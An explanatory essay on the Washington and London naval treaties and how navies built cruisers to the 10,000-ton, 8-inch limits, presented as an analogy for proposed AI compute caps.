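# Treaty cruisers: naval competition under the Washington and London limits, and what it suggests about AI compute caps

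## What the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited

From 1923 to 1936, the world's largest navies built their warships under agreed limits. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited the size and gun calibre of every new warship, and set separate limits on the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 added tonnage totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted. Both treaties expired on 31 December 1936.

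The navies kept competing while the treaties were in force, partly within the limits and partly by getting around them, and historians still disagree about how much the treaties achieved. That question also bears on some proposals for governing artificial intelligence that involve a compute cap, an agreed ceiling on the computing work that developers or countries may use to train and run AI systems. Like the naval limits, a compute cap would restrict something governments can count, and rivals could put their effort into whatever was left uncounted.

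### The battleship race of 1921

In 1921 governments still measured sea power in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (a battlecruiser carried a battleship's heavy guns but gave up some armour for speed). The United States had fifteen under construction. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922), the official report of New Zealand's delegate, Sir John Salmond, put the money already spent on them at $332 million. The American programme dated from 1916 and aimed at equality with Britain, and after the war Washington was discussing a larger one, as the history blog Naval Gazing recounts in *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018). Japan was working towards eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain ordered four very large capital ships in 1921, though the naval history site Navy General Board holds that the Treasury never meant to pay for them and that the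 government wanted them as bargaining chips.

None of the three powers could comfortably continue the naval race. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history written for the US Navy, ranks money first among the motives for stopping. The war had left Britain close to bankruptcy. In the United States, the wartime boom had turned into a deep recession, and voters wanted lower military spending. Japan had chronic economic difficulties and lacked raw materials. President Warren Harding also saw a domestic advantage in limiting navies, which was a popular cause. According to a 2010 history from the U.S. Naval Institute, he told his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, that if sweet talk failed, the other powers could have their race.

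The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. In his opening address, which the Senate published in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), Hughes argued that "one program inevitably leads to another" and that the powers had to end the competition because regulating it was impracticable. He proposed that they abandon all capital ships then being built, scrap many older ones and lay down no more for ten years. Capital ship tonnage would measure each navy's strength, and each navy's allowance of smaller warships would be proportional to that tonnage.

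Japan objected to its share. Its naval planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and Hughes was offering 60. Japan accepted 60 in return for what became Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan froze their fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. An American fleet crossing the ocean would then lack well-equipped forward bases, which partly compensated Japan for the lower ratio.

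By Salmond's count, the United States gave up thirty capital ships, built or under construction, totaling 845,740 tons. Britain gave up twenty and Japan eighteen, and each country's total was over 400,000 tons. France and Italy scrapped nothing at first because their fleets were already small enough.

### How the treaties measured a ship

Navies give a warship's weight as its displacement, in tons, because a floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water. A navy's tonnage in a category is the sum of the displacements of its ships. The treaty ton was 2,240 pounds, slightly more than a metric ton. The treaties measured a gun's power by its calibre, the inner diameter of the barrel. Small differences in calibre matter because shell weight grows much faster than calibre. A shell with twice the diameter and the same proportions weighs about eight times as much.

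A ship's weight changes as it burns fuel and uses up stores, and navies stated it in different ways, so the negotiators needed one condition in which to weigh every new ship. They called the weight in that condition standard displacement. *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), as printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, defines it as the weight of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", including guns, ammunition, provisions and drinking water, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board" (feed water supplies the boilers).

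The Americans had asked for fuel to be left out because their ships had to cross the Pacific, while an Italian ship could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, an American designer would have had to fit oil for thousands of miles into the same tonnage allowance as guns and armour. Even with this compromise, Naval Gazing judges that the American ship would still come out somewhat weaker, other things being equal. It also notes that no ship ever went to sea in the standard condition.

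The definition also left open how many shells per gun and how many weeks of food a fully equipped ship carried. In January 1931 a member of parliament, Commander Bellairs, put such questions to the Admiralty, the British naval ministry. According to Hansard (1931), it replied that the Royal Navy counted its usual number of rounds and allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings. Nine years after the signing, the Admiralty still did not know what other navies allowed for either, so it could not say exactly how they calculated the tonnage on which the limits depended.

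### The limits of 1922

The negotiators used two kinds of limit: qualitative limitation, which capped the size or guns of each ship, and quantitative limitation, which capped the number or combined tonnage of a navy's ships in a category. The table gives both, with tonnage in tons of standard displacement.

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | All other warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | no limit |
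| Total, British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | no limit |
| Total, Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | no limit |
| Total, France | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit |
| Total, Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit |
| Largest ship | 35,000 | 27,000 (up to two of 33,000) | 10,000 |
| Largest gun | 16 inches | 8 inches | 8 inches |

The navies were to reach their capital ship totals gradually. At first each kept a list of named ships, which totaled 580,450 tons for Britain, 500,650 for the United States and 301,320 for Japan. Britain could keep the *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was well above the new maximum for a single ship, because it already existed. The United States could finish two more battleships under construction and Britain could build two new ones, if each scrapped older ships in exchange. Otherwise the three navies could not lay down any capital ships until late 1931. After that they would replace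 old ships on a fixed timetable, and by 1942 Britain and the United States would have fifteen each and Japan nine.

Several clauses closed loopholes in these rules. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship, but only to protect it against aircraft and submarines. Britain, the United States and Japan could not change the number or calibre of the ship's main guns or thicken its side armour, except on one British ship, where thicker armour was allowed. The limits per ship covered anything built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party, so a shipyard could not build an oversized battleship for a foreign customer. No party could sell or give a warship to another navy. Within six months of the treaty's coming into force, navies had to remove the guns, fire-control instruments, ammunition and other equipment from ships due for scrapping, and they had to finish scrapping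 the ships within eighteen.

The carrier rules were looser. A power could convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. A carrier with any gun above 6 inches could mount at most ten guns, or eight if it exceeded 27,000 tons, not counting anti-aircraft guns and guns of 5 inches or less. According to Naval Gazing, the gun rules were meant to stop anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

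### The gap: cruisers without a total

The last column of the table comes from Articles XI and XII, which barred any warship other than a capital ship or carrier from exceeding 10,000 tons or carrying a gun above 8 inches. The treaty used the same figures to define capital ships, counting any new ship that exceeded either one, except a carrier, as a capital ship. Cruisers, which the treaty never defined, could grow to these limits. They were fast warships, smaller than battleships and larger than destroyers, that navies used to scout for the fleet and to protect or attack merchant shipping.

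The 1922 treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number or total tonnage a country could have. It would have allowed a government to build fifty cruisers of 10,000 tons each, which together would have weighed nearly as much as the whole American battle fleet.

Hughes's proposal of November 1921 would also have limited each navy's smaller warships in proportion to its capital ships, but that plan broke down over submarines and the size of the British cruiser force. Salmond reports the official British position that, having failed to persuade the conference to abolish submarines, Britain would accept no cap on cruisers, destroyers or other anti-submarine craft while submarines existed. The British told the conference that in the First World War an average of nine or ten German submarines off their coasts had tied down three thousand vessels. Naval Gazing gives another reason, that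 Britain believed it needed seventy cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. Both reasons were probably true, but the demand for seventy cruisers seems to have mattered more in the long run, because the British cabinet was still insisting on it in 1927.

The powers limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number. This was close to what Hughes had dismissed in his opening speech as mere "resolves with respect to the method" of continuing a competition.

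People saw the problem before the treaty came into force. Salmond told his government in July 1922 that the treaty did not limit the number or total tonnage of cruisers, or the numbers of destroyers and submarines. He also regretted that it did not limit military aircraft, since these might become the battleship's most formidable enemy. That December, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked for a new conference on warships under 10,000 tons. According to a United Press Association cable report headed *New American Scheme*, the committee warned that some nations were planning larger programmes of the kinds of warship the treaty had not restricted.

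### The totals of 1930

After an attempt at Geneva failed in 1927, the London conference of 1930 capped the totals for the remaining categories of warship. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* defines a cruiser as a surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, of more than 1,850 tons or with a gun above 5.1 inches. It divides cruisers by gun size alone. Those with a gun above 6.1 inches came to be called heavy cruisers, and the rest light cruisers. A light cruiser could still be as large as a heavy one, because the only limit on its size was the 10,000 tons set in 1922.

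| Article 16 limits, in tons | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Maximum number of heavy cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The limits were a bargain between navies with different needs. Britain, which had long sea routes to guard, was allowed the most light cruisers. The United States was allowed the most heavy cruisers, but could exchange each of its last three for 15,166 tons of light cruisers. Exchanging all three would bring its cruiser total to 338,998 tons, against Britain's 339,000. Japan was allowed about 70 per cent of the American figure in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, the ships its admirals cared about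 most. As a concession, the United States agreed to build its last three heavy cruisers slowly and to finish the eighteenth no earlier than 1938. Until then, Japan's heavy cruiser strength would be more than 60 per cent of the American figure, reaching about 72 per cent in 1935.

The totals applied to ships completed by 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired. Article 19 gave them effect before then by barring a navy from laying down more tonnage than it needed to reach its total or to replace ships nearing the end of their permitted life.

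At London, the five powers also gave up the capital ships they could have started between 1931 and 1936, with an exception for France and Italy, and Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to dispose of nine more old ones between them. New submarines could not exceed 2,000 tons or carry a gun above 5.1 inches, apart from three larger ones for each navy. Aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less, which the 1922 definition had left out, now counted against a navy's carrier total. Surface warships of 600 tons or less remained free of all limits, as did those up to 2,000 tons if they were slow, lightly armed and without torpedoes.

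France and Italy signed the 1930 treaty but did not join Part III, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed "as between themselves" to limit their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 24 left the corresponding French and Italian obligations to a later agreement. French and Italian cruisers remained under the 1922 rules, which limited individual ships but not totals. Because this left the other three exposed to building by navies outside Part III, they included a safeguard. Under Article 21, a party that thought such building threatened its security could raise its own totals after giving notice and reasons, and the other two could then raise theirs in proportion.

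### What navies had to report

Under the 1922 treaty, each power had to tell the others about the capital ships and carriers it built as replacements, including the dates of authorisation, keel laying and completion, and the standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draft (depth below the waterline). It did not have to give such notice for cruisers built for its own fleet, but it did for cruisers its shipyards built for countries outside the treaty, because Article XVI covered all warships built for those countries.

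Article 10 of the 1930 treaty, which all five powers accepted, filled most of this gap. Within a month of laying down a cruiser, destroyer or submarine, and again within a month of completing it, a government had to report the ship's classification, standard displacement, dimensions, draft and largest gun. It did not have to report the number of guns, armour thickness, engine power or speed, which separate a good cruiser from a poor one of the same weight.

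Neither treaty let foreign officers inspect ships, shipyards or plans. A rival could roughly check whether a ship's declared length, beam and draft fitted its declared weight, but the ship's own government had supplied all four numbers.

### The 1936 treaty and the end of the limits

The Washington treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless any party gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. Japan gave formal notice in 1934, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of a second London conference when the others refused to grant Japan equal naval limits.

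The United States, Britain and France then signed a looser treaty, which limited individual ships but not total tonnage. Its limits, in NavWeaps' text of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, included 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns for capital ships (16-inch if any of the Washington powers did not agree to the lower limit) and 23,000 tons for carriers. The signatories also agreed not to start any heavy cruisers, or any light cruisers above 8,000 tons, before 1943. A party could depart from most of these limits if a power outside the treaty built larger ships than it allowed.

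In return they promised each other far more information. Each would announce its building programme every year and, at least four months before laying a keel, send the others details of the ship, which now included its designed speed, horsepower and number of guns. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, conceded to the Senate that the treaty was "less rigid and less far-reaching" than its predecessors. He explained in his testimony, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the old totals and ratios. He hoped a more flexible treaty might last longer.

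Most of the dates below come from the treaty texts. The date the 1930 treaty entered into force comes from the UK Parliament's treaty database, and the opening date of the last conference comes from the U.S. Department of State's *London Naval Conference, 1935*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 1921 | Hughes presents the American plan at Washington |
| 6 February 1922 | Five powers sign the Washington treaty |
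| 17 August 1923 | The Washington treaty comes into force |
| 1927 | The Geneva conference on cruisers and smaller warships fails |
| 22 April 1930 | Five powers sign the London treaty; three accept its totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
| 31 December 1930 | The London treaty comes into force |
| 1934 | Japan gives notice that it will leave the treaty limits |
| 9 December 1935 | The second London conference opens |
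| 15 January 1936 | Japan withdraws from the conference |
| 25 March 1936 | The United States, Britain and France sign the looser treaty, due to start on 1 January 1937 |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty and the 1930 limits expire |

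## Why the largest permitted cruiser became the normal cruiser

Between 1922 and 1930 the five treaty navies laid down fifty cruisers with 8-inch guns and designed forty-four of them to the full 10,000 tons. The negotiators had set those figures as maximums, but most naval staffs used them as a specification. A ship designed to both limits became known as a treaty cruiser.

### Where 10,000 tons and 8 inches came from

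Naval Gazing traces the limit to Britain's Hawkins class, four cruisers designed during the First World War to hunt German raiders in distant seas. They displaced about 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. Britain did not finish the last of them until 1925, so ships it had just built or was still building would have exceeded a much lower limit.

The Americans wanted ships of this size too. American officers in wartime London had admired the Hawkins design, according to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994). In 1920 Rear Admiral Thomas Badger proposed ten scout cruisers of 10,000 tons each to the General Board, the committee of senior admirals that advised the US Navy's civilian head. The board recommended a similar programme the following year. Hughes was following the board's advice when he proposed the 10,000-ton and 8-inch limits in December 1921.

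The board was thinking of the Pacific, where the United States had few bases. The newest American cruisers, the Omaha class of 7,050 tons, could not carry enough fuel for the distances there. The board wanted a range of 10,000 miles and a speed of 35 knots, which required a bigger hull. It also wanted a heavier gun than the Omahas' 6-inch. An 8-inch shell weighed about 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell about 100, though a crew could load the lighter shell by hand and fire it much faster.

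Japan needed less range because it had bases throughout the western Pacific. Its war plan was to wear down an American fleet on the long voyage west and then destroy it in one decisive battle. Before that battle, Japanese cruisers and other light forces would have to break through the screen of smaller ships around the American battleships. This called for heavily armed cruisers, so Japan had little reason to press for a lower limit either.

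### The incentive to build to the limit

A naval staff planning a cruiser in 1923 knew that the largest cruiser an opponent could lawfully build was 10,000 tons. The Washington Treaty did not limit a fleet's total cruiser tonnage, so a smaller cruiser saved only money and did not free up tonnage for another ship. It would also have less weight available for guns, armour, engines and fuel, and would serve for perhaps twenty years. If it met a 10,000-ton opponent in that time, it would probably lose, and it might not be fast enough to escape.

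Every other naval staff could work this out too. Building smaller cruisers was safe only if all the rivals did the same, and the treaty gave no assurance that they would. So each navy had a reason to build to the treaty limit, even if all of them would have preferred cheaper ships.

The ceiling also removed a risk that had discouraged large cruisers. Without a limit, a navy that paid for a 10,000-ton cruiser might see a rival build a 12,000-ton one a year later. Under the treaty, no lawful cruiser could be bigger or carry a heavier gun, so the largest permitted ship was a fairly safe investment.

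Officers at the time described their motives in much the same way. In September 1931 a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute explained that Americans felt they needed treaty cruisers because the rules permitted nothing larger or stronger of that type, and because other navies had them. The writer thought the conference had created a type that European navies could not justify from the experience of the war.

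It was not certain that the bigger gun would win. The same writer estimated that a 6-inch cruiser could fire two to three times as many shots a minute as an 8-inch cruiser with the same number of guns. As the 8-inch shell weighed two and a half times as much, the two ships would fire roughly the same weight of shell. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, Jones, the US Navy's leading authority on arms limitation, rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun in 1929 and thought it fully as effective at normal battle ranges. The 8-inch gun kept its advantage at long range and against armour. That was probably enough for a cautious staff, because too small a gun could lose them ships, which was worse than wasting money on a larger gun than they needed.

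### The ships that do not fit

Six of the fifty 8-inch cruisers were well below the weight limit. Four were Japanese: the *Furutaka* and *Kako*, laid down in late 1922, and two near-sisters laid down in early 1924. Japan declared them at 7,100 tons each, with six 8-inch guns. It had planned the first pair before the Washington conference, so their size is weak evidence of how its navy responded to the treaty. The later pair reused much of the same design. Japan declared every 8-inch cruiser it began after those four at 10,000 tons.

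The British exceptions, *York* and *Exeter*, are more telling because Britain chose to build them after it had started several treaty cruisers. They displaced about 8,400 tons and also carried six 8-inch guns. Britain had long trade routes to patrol and limited money, so it had more to gain than the others from a cheaper ship. The Admiralty was also having trouble with the 8-inch gun. Fanning reports that in February 1926 the officer responsible for its ships and equipment suggested a smaller calibre, partly to save money, and that later that year the director of gunnery development halfheartedly proposed giving up the 8-inch gun altogether. Britain was willing to build below the weight limit, but it still put 8-inch guns in both ships because it was not yet willing to send out a new cruiser with a lighter gun than its rivals had.

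France and Italy did build some smaller cruisers in these years, with guns of about 6 inches. The pressure to match the largest ship was strongest for cruisers that a navy expected to fight other cruisers, and weaker for those meant to patrol or deal with destroyers.

### Action and reaction

The table counts 8-inch cruisers by the year in which builders laid the keel. The British figures include two ships for Australia.

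| | 1922 | 1923 | 1924 | 1925 | 1926 | 1927 | 1928 | 1929 | 1930 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | – | – | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – | – | 15 |
| United States | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 6 | – | 3 | 11 |
| Japan | 2 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | – | – | 12 |
| France | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 6 |
| Italy | – | – | – | 2 | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Britain, Japan and France all laid down their first 10,000-ton cruisers between September and November 1924. Designing such a ship took many months, so none of them can have been responding to a ship another had just laid down. All three were bound by the same treaty, and they probably expected one another to build to its limits.

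The American case looks more like a reaction. The US Navy's supporters in Congress pointed to British and Japanese building, and in December 1924 Congress authorised eight cruisers of 10,000 tons but at first provided no money for them. The first was laid down almost two years later. By 1927, on Braisted's count, the British Empire had thirteen treaty cruisers under construction and Japan had eight under construction or planned, while the United States had laid down only two. It began the other six in 1928. Italy, which had won equality with France in battleships at Washington, had matched the French number of 8-inch cruisers by the end of 1930.

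Domestic politics also influenced these decisions. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, presented his cruiser programme in October 1923 partly as relief for unemployment, and named the shipyards that might get the work. The Labour government that followed cut the programme from eight cruisers to five, the British ships of 1924 in the table. Winston Churchill, finance minister in the next government, opposed further cruisers because he saw no threat in the Far East that required them. He lost in 1925, after Baldwin judged that the navy's political chiefs would resign if overruled and that Churchill would not.

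### The failure at Geneva in 1927

In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four signatories of the Washington treaty to a conference on the classes of warship whose total tonnage it had not limited. He wanted to avoid paying for a race in cruisers. Congress had just insisted on funding three that he had left out of his budget, and some members were trying to authorise ten more. France and Italy declined, and American, British and Japanese delegates met at Geneva on 20 June.

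The Americans proposed a single cruiser total for each navy, of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for themselves and Britain and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Each navy could divide its total as it liked. At 10,000 tons a ship, the American total would have allowed twenty-five to thirty large cruisers. The General Board opposed dividing cruisers into classes because it feared that the United States would then have to build smaller ships without the range for the Pacific.

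*Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) explains how the Admiralty arrived at its demand for 70 cruisers. The Admiralty allowed 25 to accompany the battle fleet, at five for every three battleships, and 45 to protect trade. At any moment 12 of the 45 might be refitting or refuelling, which would leave about one cruiser for every 2,500 miles of Britain's 80,000 miles of trade routes. The same formula, adjusted for the amount of shipping each country had at sea and how far it travelled, gave the United States 47 cruisers and Japan 21.

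Britain could not afford seventy ships of 10,000 tons, so it proposed to limit the number of large 8-inch cruisers and hold the rest to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The British argued that if the conference set only a total for all cruisers, every navy would keep building to the higher limit. Hall finds some logic in this but thinks the Americans had good reason to be suspicious. Britain had itself laid down thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers since 1922. And the danger to its food supplies in the First World War had come from submarines, against which it had needed destroyers more than cruisers.

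The Americans and the British disagreed even about what to discuss first. Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, refused to discuss numbers of ships until the two sides had agreed on total tonnage, while William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the British navy, refused to discuss tonnage until he had secured his seventy cruisers. The US Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, had seen British figures ranging from 462,000 to 596,000 tons, and told the British ambassador that accepting them would make his government a "laughing stock". Admiral Jones raised the American offer to 400,000 tons, but also claimed the right to twenty-five large cruisers. Kellogg had not known about this claim, and Gibson later denied that the delegation had made it.

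In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise that the Americans seemed likely to consider. It would give Britain twelve 8-inch cruisers and Japan eight, and set a combined tonnage limit for cruisers and destroyers. The British cabinet called its delegates home to explain themselves. Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the navy, considered the tonnage too low and refused to concede equality with the United States in every class of ship. Britain then made a new offer that limited future small cruisers to 6,000 tons and 6-inch guns. The Americans calculated that it would give Britain 426,000 tons of cruisers, with 120,000 tons in twelve large ships and 306,000 in fifty-eight smaller ones averaging about 5,300 tons each. Gibson would not accept the restriction to 6-inch guns, and the conference ended on 4 August without an agreement. Lord Cecil, the other leading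 British delegate, blamed his own government and resigned from it.

Poor preparation made matters worse, because neither navy had discussed its figures with the other beforehand. But better diplomacy might still not have solved the problem left by the 1922 ceiling. Britain had bases around the world and could use small cruisers, so it wanted to stop others from building large ones that it would feel obliged to match. The United States had few bases and found large cruisers more useful, so a rule that favoured small ships would have weakened its fleet.

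### The American act of 1929 and the bargain of 1930

The failure at Geneva helped the American supporters of a larger navy. They first asked Congress for seventy-one ships, including twenty-five cruisers of 10,000 tons. After protests from churches, peace societies and people worried about the cost, the House reduced this to fifteen cruisers and one aircraft carrier. The Senate passed the bill on 5 February 1929 by 68 votes to 12, and Coolidge signed it that month. With the eight authorised in 1924, the United States now had twenty-three treaty cruisers authorised. These and the ten older Omahas would give the navy just over 300,000 tons of cruisers, the upper figure the Americans had proposed at Geneva.

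In 1928 Britain and France agreed on a plan to limit cruisers with 8-inch guns but not those with 6-inch guns, which Britain wanted. The United States wanted the 8-inch ships and rejected the plan.

New governments on both sides then broke the deadlock. In April 1929 Gibson, now speaking for President Herbert Hoover, suggested a "yardstick" that would compare cruisers by age and gun calibre as well as tonnage, so that a navy with many small cruisers could count as equal to one with fewer large ones. The experts struggled to agree on the formula. Jones, for instance, thought that a cruiser kept 60 per cent of its value at the end of its life, while the General Board thought 50. But the proposal reopened talks, and Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government, which took office that June, reduced Britain's requirement from seventy cruisers to fifty.

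The London treaty of 1930 set tonnage totals for cruisers, as the Americans had asked at Geneva, and a separate limit on 8-inch ships, as the British had asked. Britain accepted a total of 339,000 tons of cruisers, 87,000 less than its last offer at Geneva had implied. The United States accepted eighteen heavy cruisers instead of the twenty-three that Congress had authorised. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) attributes the agreement mainly to the collapse of the world economy and a shared determination not to repeat the failure at Geneva.

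For Japan, the heavy cruiser limit matched the fleet it already had or was building:

- Four ships declared at 7,100 tons: 28,400 tons
- Eight ships declared at 10,000 tons: 80,000 tons
- Total: 108,400 tons, exactly the Japanese allowance

Japan had laid down the last of these twelve ships in December 1928, sixteen months before it signed the treaty. Britain's allowance of 146,800 tons also exactly matched ships it had laid down by the end of 1928, thirteen of 10,000 tons and two of 8,400. The four old Hawkins-class ships did not fit within this limit, since their 7.5-inch guns made them heavy cruisers under the new definition. The minister in charge of the navy told parliament in April 1930 that two of them would be due for replacement in 1934 and 1935 and that Britain could replace the others in 1936 (Hansard 1930).

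Neither country had to give up a modern heavy cruiser, but neither could start another while the limit lasted, except to replace an old ship. The United States, by contrast, had begun only eleven of its eighteen by the end of 1930, so it could still build seven more, though the treaty cancelled five that Congress had approved.

### Would navies have built these cruisers without the treaty?

American drawings from before the treaty suggest that the United States would probably have built large cruisers with 8-inch guns even without it. Shipscribe's *Cruiser Preliminary Design Drawings*, a catalogue of US Navy sketches, includes twelve designs for a new scout cruiser, dated between October 1919 and March 1921. All twelve have 8-inch guns, usually eight, and they range from 8,250 to 12,000 tons. These figures are not in the treaty's standard displacement. The navy's sketches from January 1925,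 for ships that had to meet the 10,000-ton limit, are marked at about 11,400 tons, apparently on the older measure. If that is a fair conversion, eleven of the twelve earlier designs would have met the limit, several of them only just.

A design sketch does not show that a navy intended to build the ship, however. In 1915 the same designers drew thirty-one scout cruisers, from 4,000 to 32,000 tons and with guns of up to 16 inches. The navy built none of them and chose the much smaller Omaha. The General Board's request for 10,000-ton cruisers in 1921 is better evidence of the admirals' intentions, but Congress voted the money only after Britain and Japan had begun building. Without those foreign ships, the American cruisers might have come later or in smaller numbers.

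Japan was also moving to the 8-inch gun before the treaty, in a ship of about 7,000 tons. Without the treaty, it might still have built larger cruisers if the Americans had built theirs. The European navies seem the least likely to have done so. The Naval Institute writer recalled in 1931 that before the conference they had been interested mainly in battlecruisers and in light cruisers with 6-inch guns. Britain had the large Hawkins-class cruisers, but it was short of money and had many cruisers left over from the war. Without a common treaty limit, Britain, France and Italy seem unlikely to have all chosen the same large and expensive type within a year of one another.

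Without the treaty, there would also have been no agreed limit on cruiser size. One of the American sketches of 1921 was probably already over the limit, and a rival could have responded by building a larger ship. Naval Gazing suggests a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns as an example of what the treaties prevented. The limit probably made the average new cruiser of the 1920s bigger than it would otherwise have been, while keeping the biggest ones smaller.

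## How designers competed within 10,000 tons

Once a navy had decided to build a 10,000-ton cruiser, it could outdo its rivals only in quality, by getting more fighting power out of the same weight. Designers divided the standard displacement among the hull, machinery, guns and armour, so a ton added to one had to come out of another.

### The weight budget

The table below reconstructs such a budget in round numbers for a ship with the guns and engines of the *Pensacola*, the first American treaty cruiser. NavWeaps lists a mounting with two 8-inch guns at 187 tons and one with three at about 250 tons. The *Pensacola* had two of each, and shells and powder for the ten guns, at 125 rounds per gun, added 195 tons. The machinery figure assumes 45 pounds for each of the ship's 107,000 horsepower, a plausible value for the period. The hull figure is also assumed, and the armour figure is the weight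 left over.

| | Tons |
|---|---|
| Hull, fittings, crew and stores | 5,500 |
| Machinery | 2,150 |
| Guns, mountings, ammunition and other weapons | 1,200 |
| Armour | 1,150 |
| Total | 10,000 |

Steel one inch thick weighs about 41 pounds per square foot. Suppose the armour has to cover 300 feet of the ship's length, enough for the engines, boilers and magazines (the ammunition stores). A belt, the vertical armour along the waterline, would weigh about 130 tons per inch of thickness if it stood 12 feet high on both sides. An armoured deck 60 feet wide would weigh about 330 tons per inch. The 1,150 tons would allow a 3-inch belt and a 1.5-inch deck, leaving about 265 tons for bulkheads, magazines and turret bases. The real *Pensacola* was close to this, with a belt 2.5 to 4 inches thick and decks of 1 to 1.75 inches.

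Another three-gun turret and its ammunition would add about 310 tons, even if the hull did not have to grow to fit them. Taking that weight from the armor belt would thin it from 3 inches to little more than half an inch.

Higher speed also required more weight. The power a ship needs rises at least as fast as the cube of its speed, so going from 33 to 35 knots takes about a fifth more power. Two American sketches of January 1921 in Shipscribe's catalogue have the same eight guns in the same turrets, but the 33-knot ship displaces 10,250 tons and the 35-knot ship 10,750. Part of the difference may be fuel or armour. Taking all 500 tons out of the armour in the table would remove the belt and a third of an inch of the deck.

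In March 1921, the US Navy's designers redrew a 12,000-ton scout cruiser design, with eight guns and a speed of 34.5 knots, at 10,000 tons. They kept the guns and speed, but the smaller ship had "greatly reduced armor protection", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Preliminary Design Plan for a "10000 Ton Scout" Cruiser*.

After the treaty, American designers first tried to fit too much into one ship. Their Sketch A of November 1923 had twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots. Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"* records that its only armour was light plating on the conning tower (the armoured command post), but it was still too heavy and too costly. A draft of about January 1925 kept the twelve guns but cut the speed to 32.5 knots and the length by 20 feet, which freed enough weight for some armour, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Light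 Cruiser ... Design # 1* (2008). In *Light Cruiser ... Design # 5*, from the same collection, regaining half a knot required another 16 feet of boiler rooms.

By April the designers had cut the design to ten guns, with a speed of 32.5 knots. This draft was close to the ship the navy built, and its armour was meant to stop only destroyers' shells, according to Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 18-B*. That armour would have given limited protection against another treaty cruiser.

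Stopping 8-inch shells took far more weight. Shells slow down as they travel, so a belt keeps them out only beyond a certain distance. At long range they fall steeply, so a deck keeps them out only within a certain distance. NavWeaps reproduces American penetration figures from 1942 for the 8-inch gun on most of these cruisers. A 3-inch belt would stop that gun's shells only beyond 29,600 yards and a 1.5-inch deck only within 17,600, so a ship with both would not be safe at any distance. An 8-inch belt and a 3-inch deck would protect a ship between 12,400 and 26,400 yards, but by the arithmetic above they would weigh about 2,000 tons, nearly twice the whole armour budget. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) concluded that these cruisers "cannot long survive contact with each other".

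### How five navies spent the weight

The table compares five classes using the figures their navies declared or designed for. The British row uses Navypedia's data for the Kent class, the first group of the County class.

| Class | First keel | Standard tons | Main guns | Speed in knots | Belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent (Britain) | 1924 | 9,750–9,870 | eight 8-inch | 31.5 | 1-inch plating |
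| Duquesne (France) | 1924 | 10,000 | eight 8-inch | 34 | none |
| Myoko (Japan) | 1924 | 10,000 | ten 7.9-inch | 35.5 | 4 inches |
| Pensacola (United States) | 1926 | 9,100 | ten 8-inch | 32.5 | 2.5–4 inches |
| Zara (Italy) | 1929 | 10,000 | eight 8-inch | 32 | 5.9 inches |

Britain wanted ships that could patrol distant trade routes for weeks in any weather. The Kents had long, high-sided hulls, carried over 3,000 tons of oil and could steam 13,300 nautical miles at 12 knots. The treaty's tonnage limit excluded the oil but included the hull that held it. The designers gave the ships no proper belt and put much of the armour into boxes up to 4.4 inches thick around the magazines, because a shell in a magazine could blow up the ship, while one in the boiler room might stop it. In 1931 the Naval Institute writer counted six British 8-inch cruisers protecting trade overseas and thought this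 was the right use for them.

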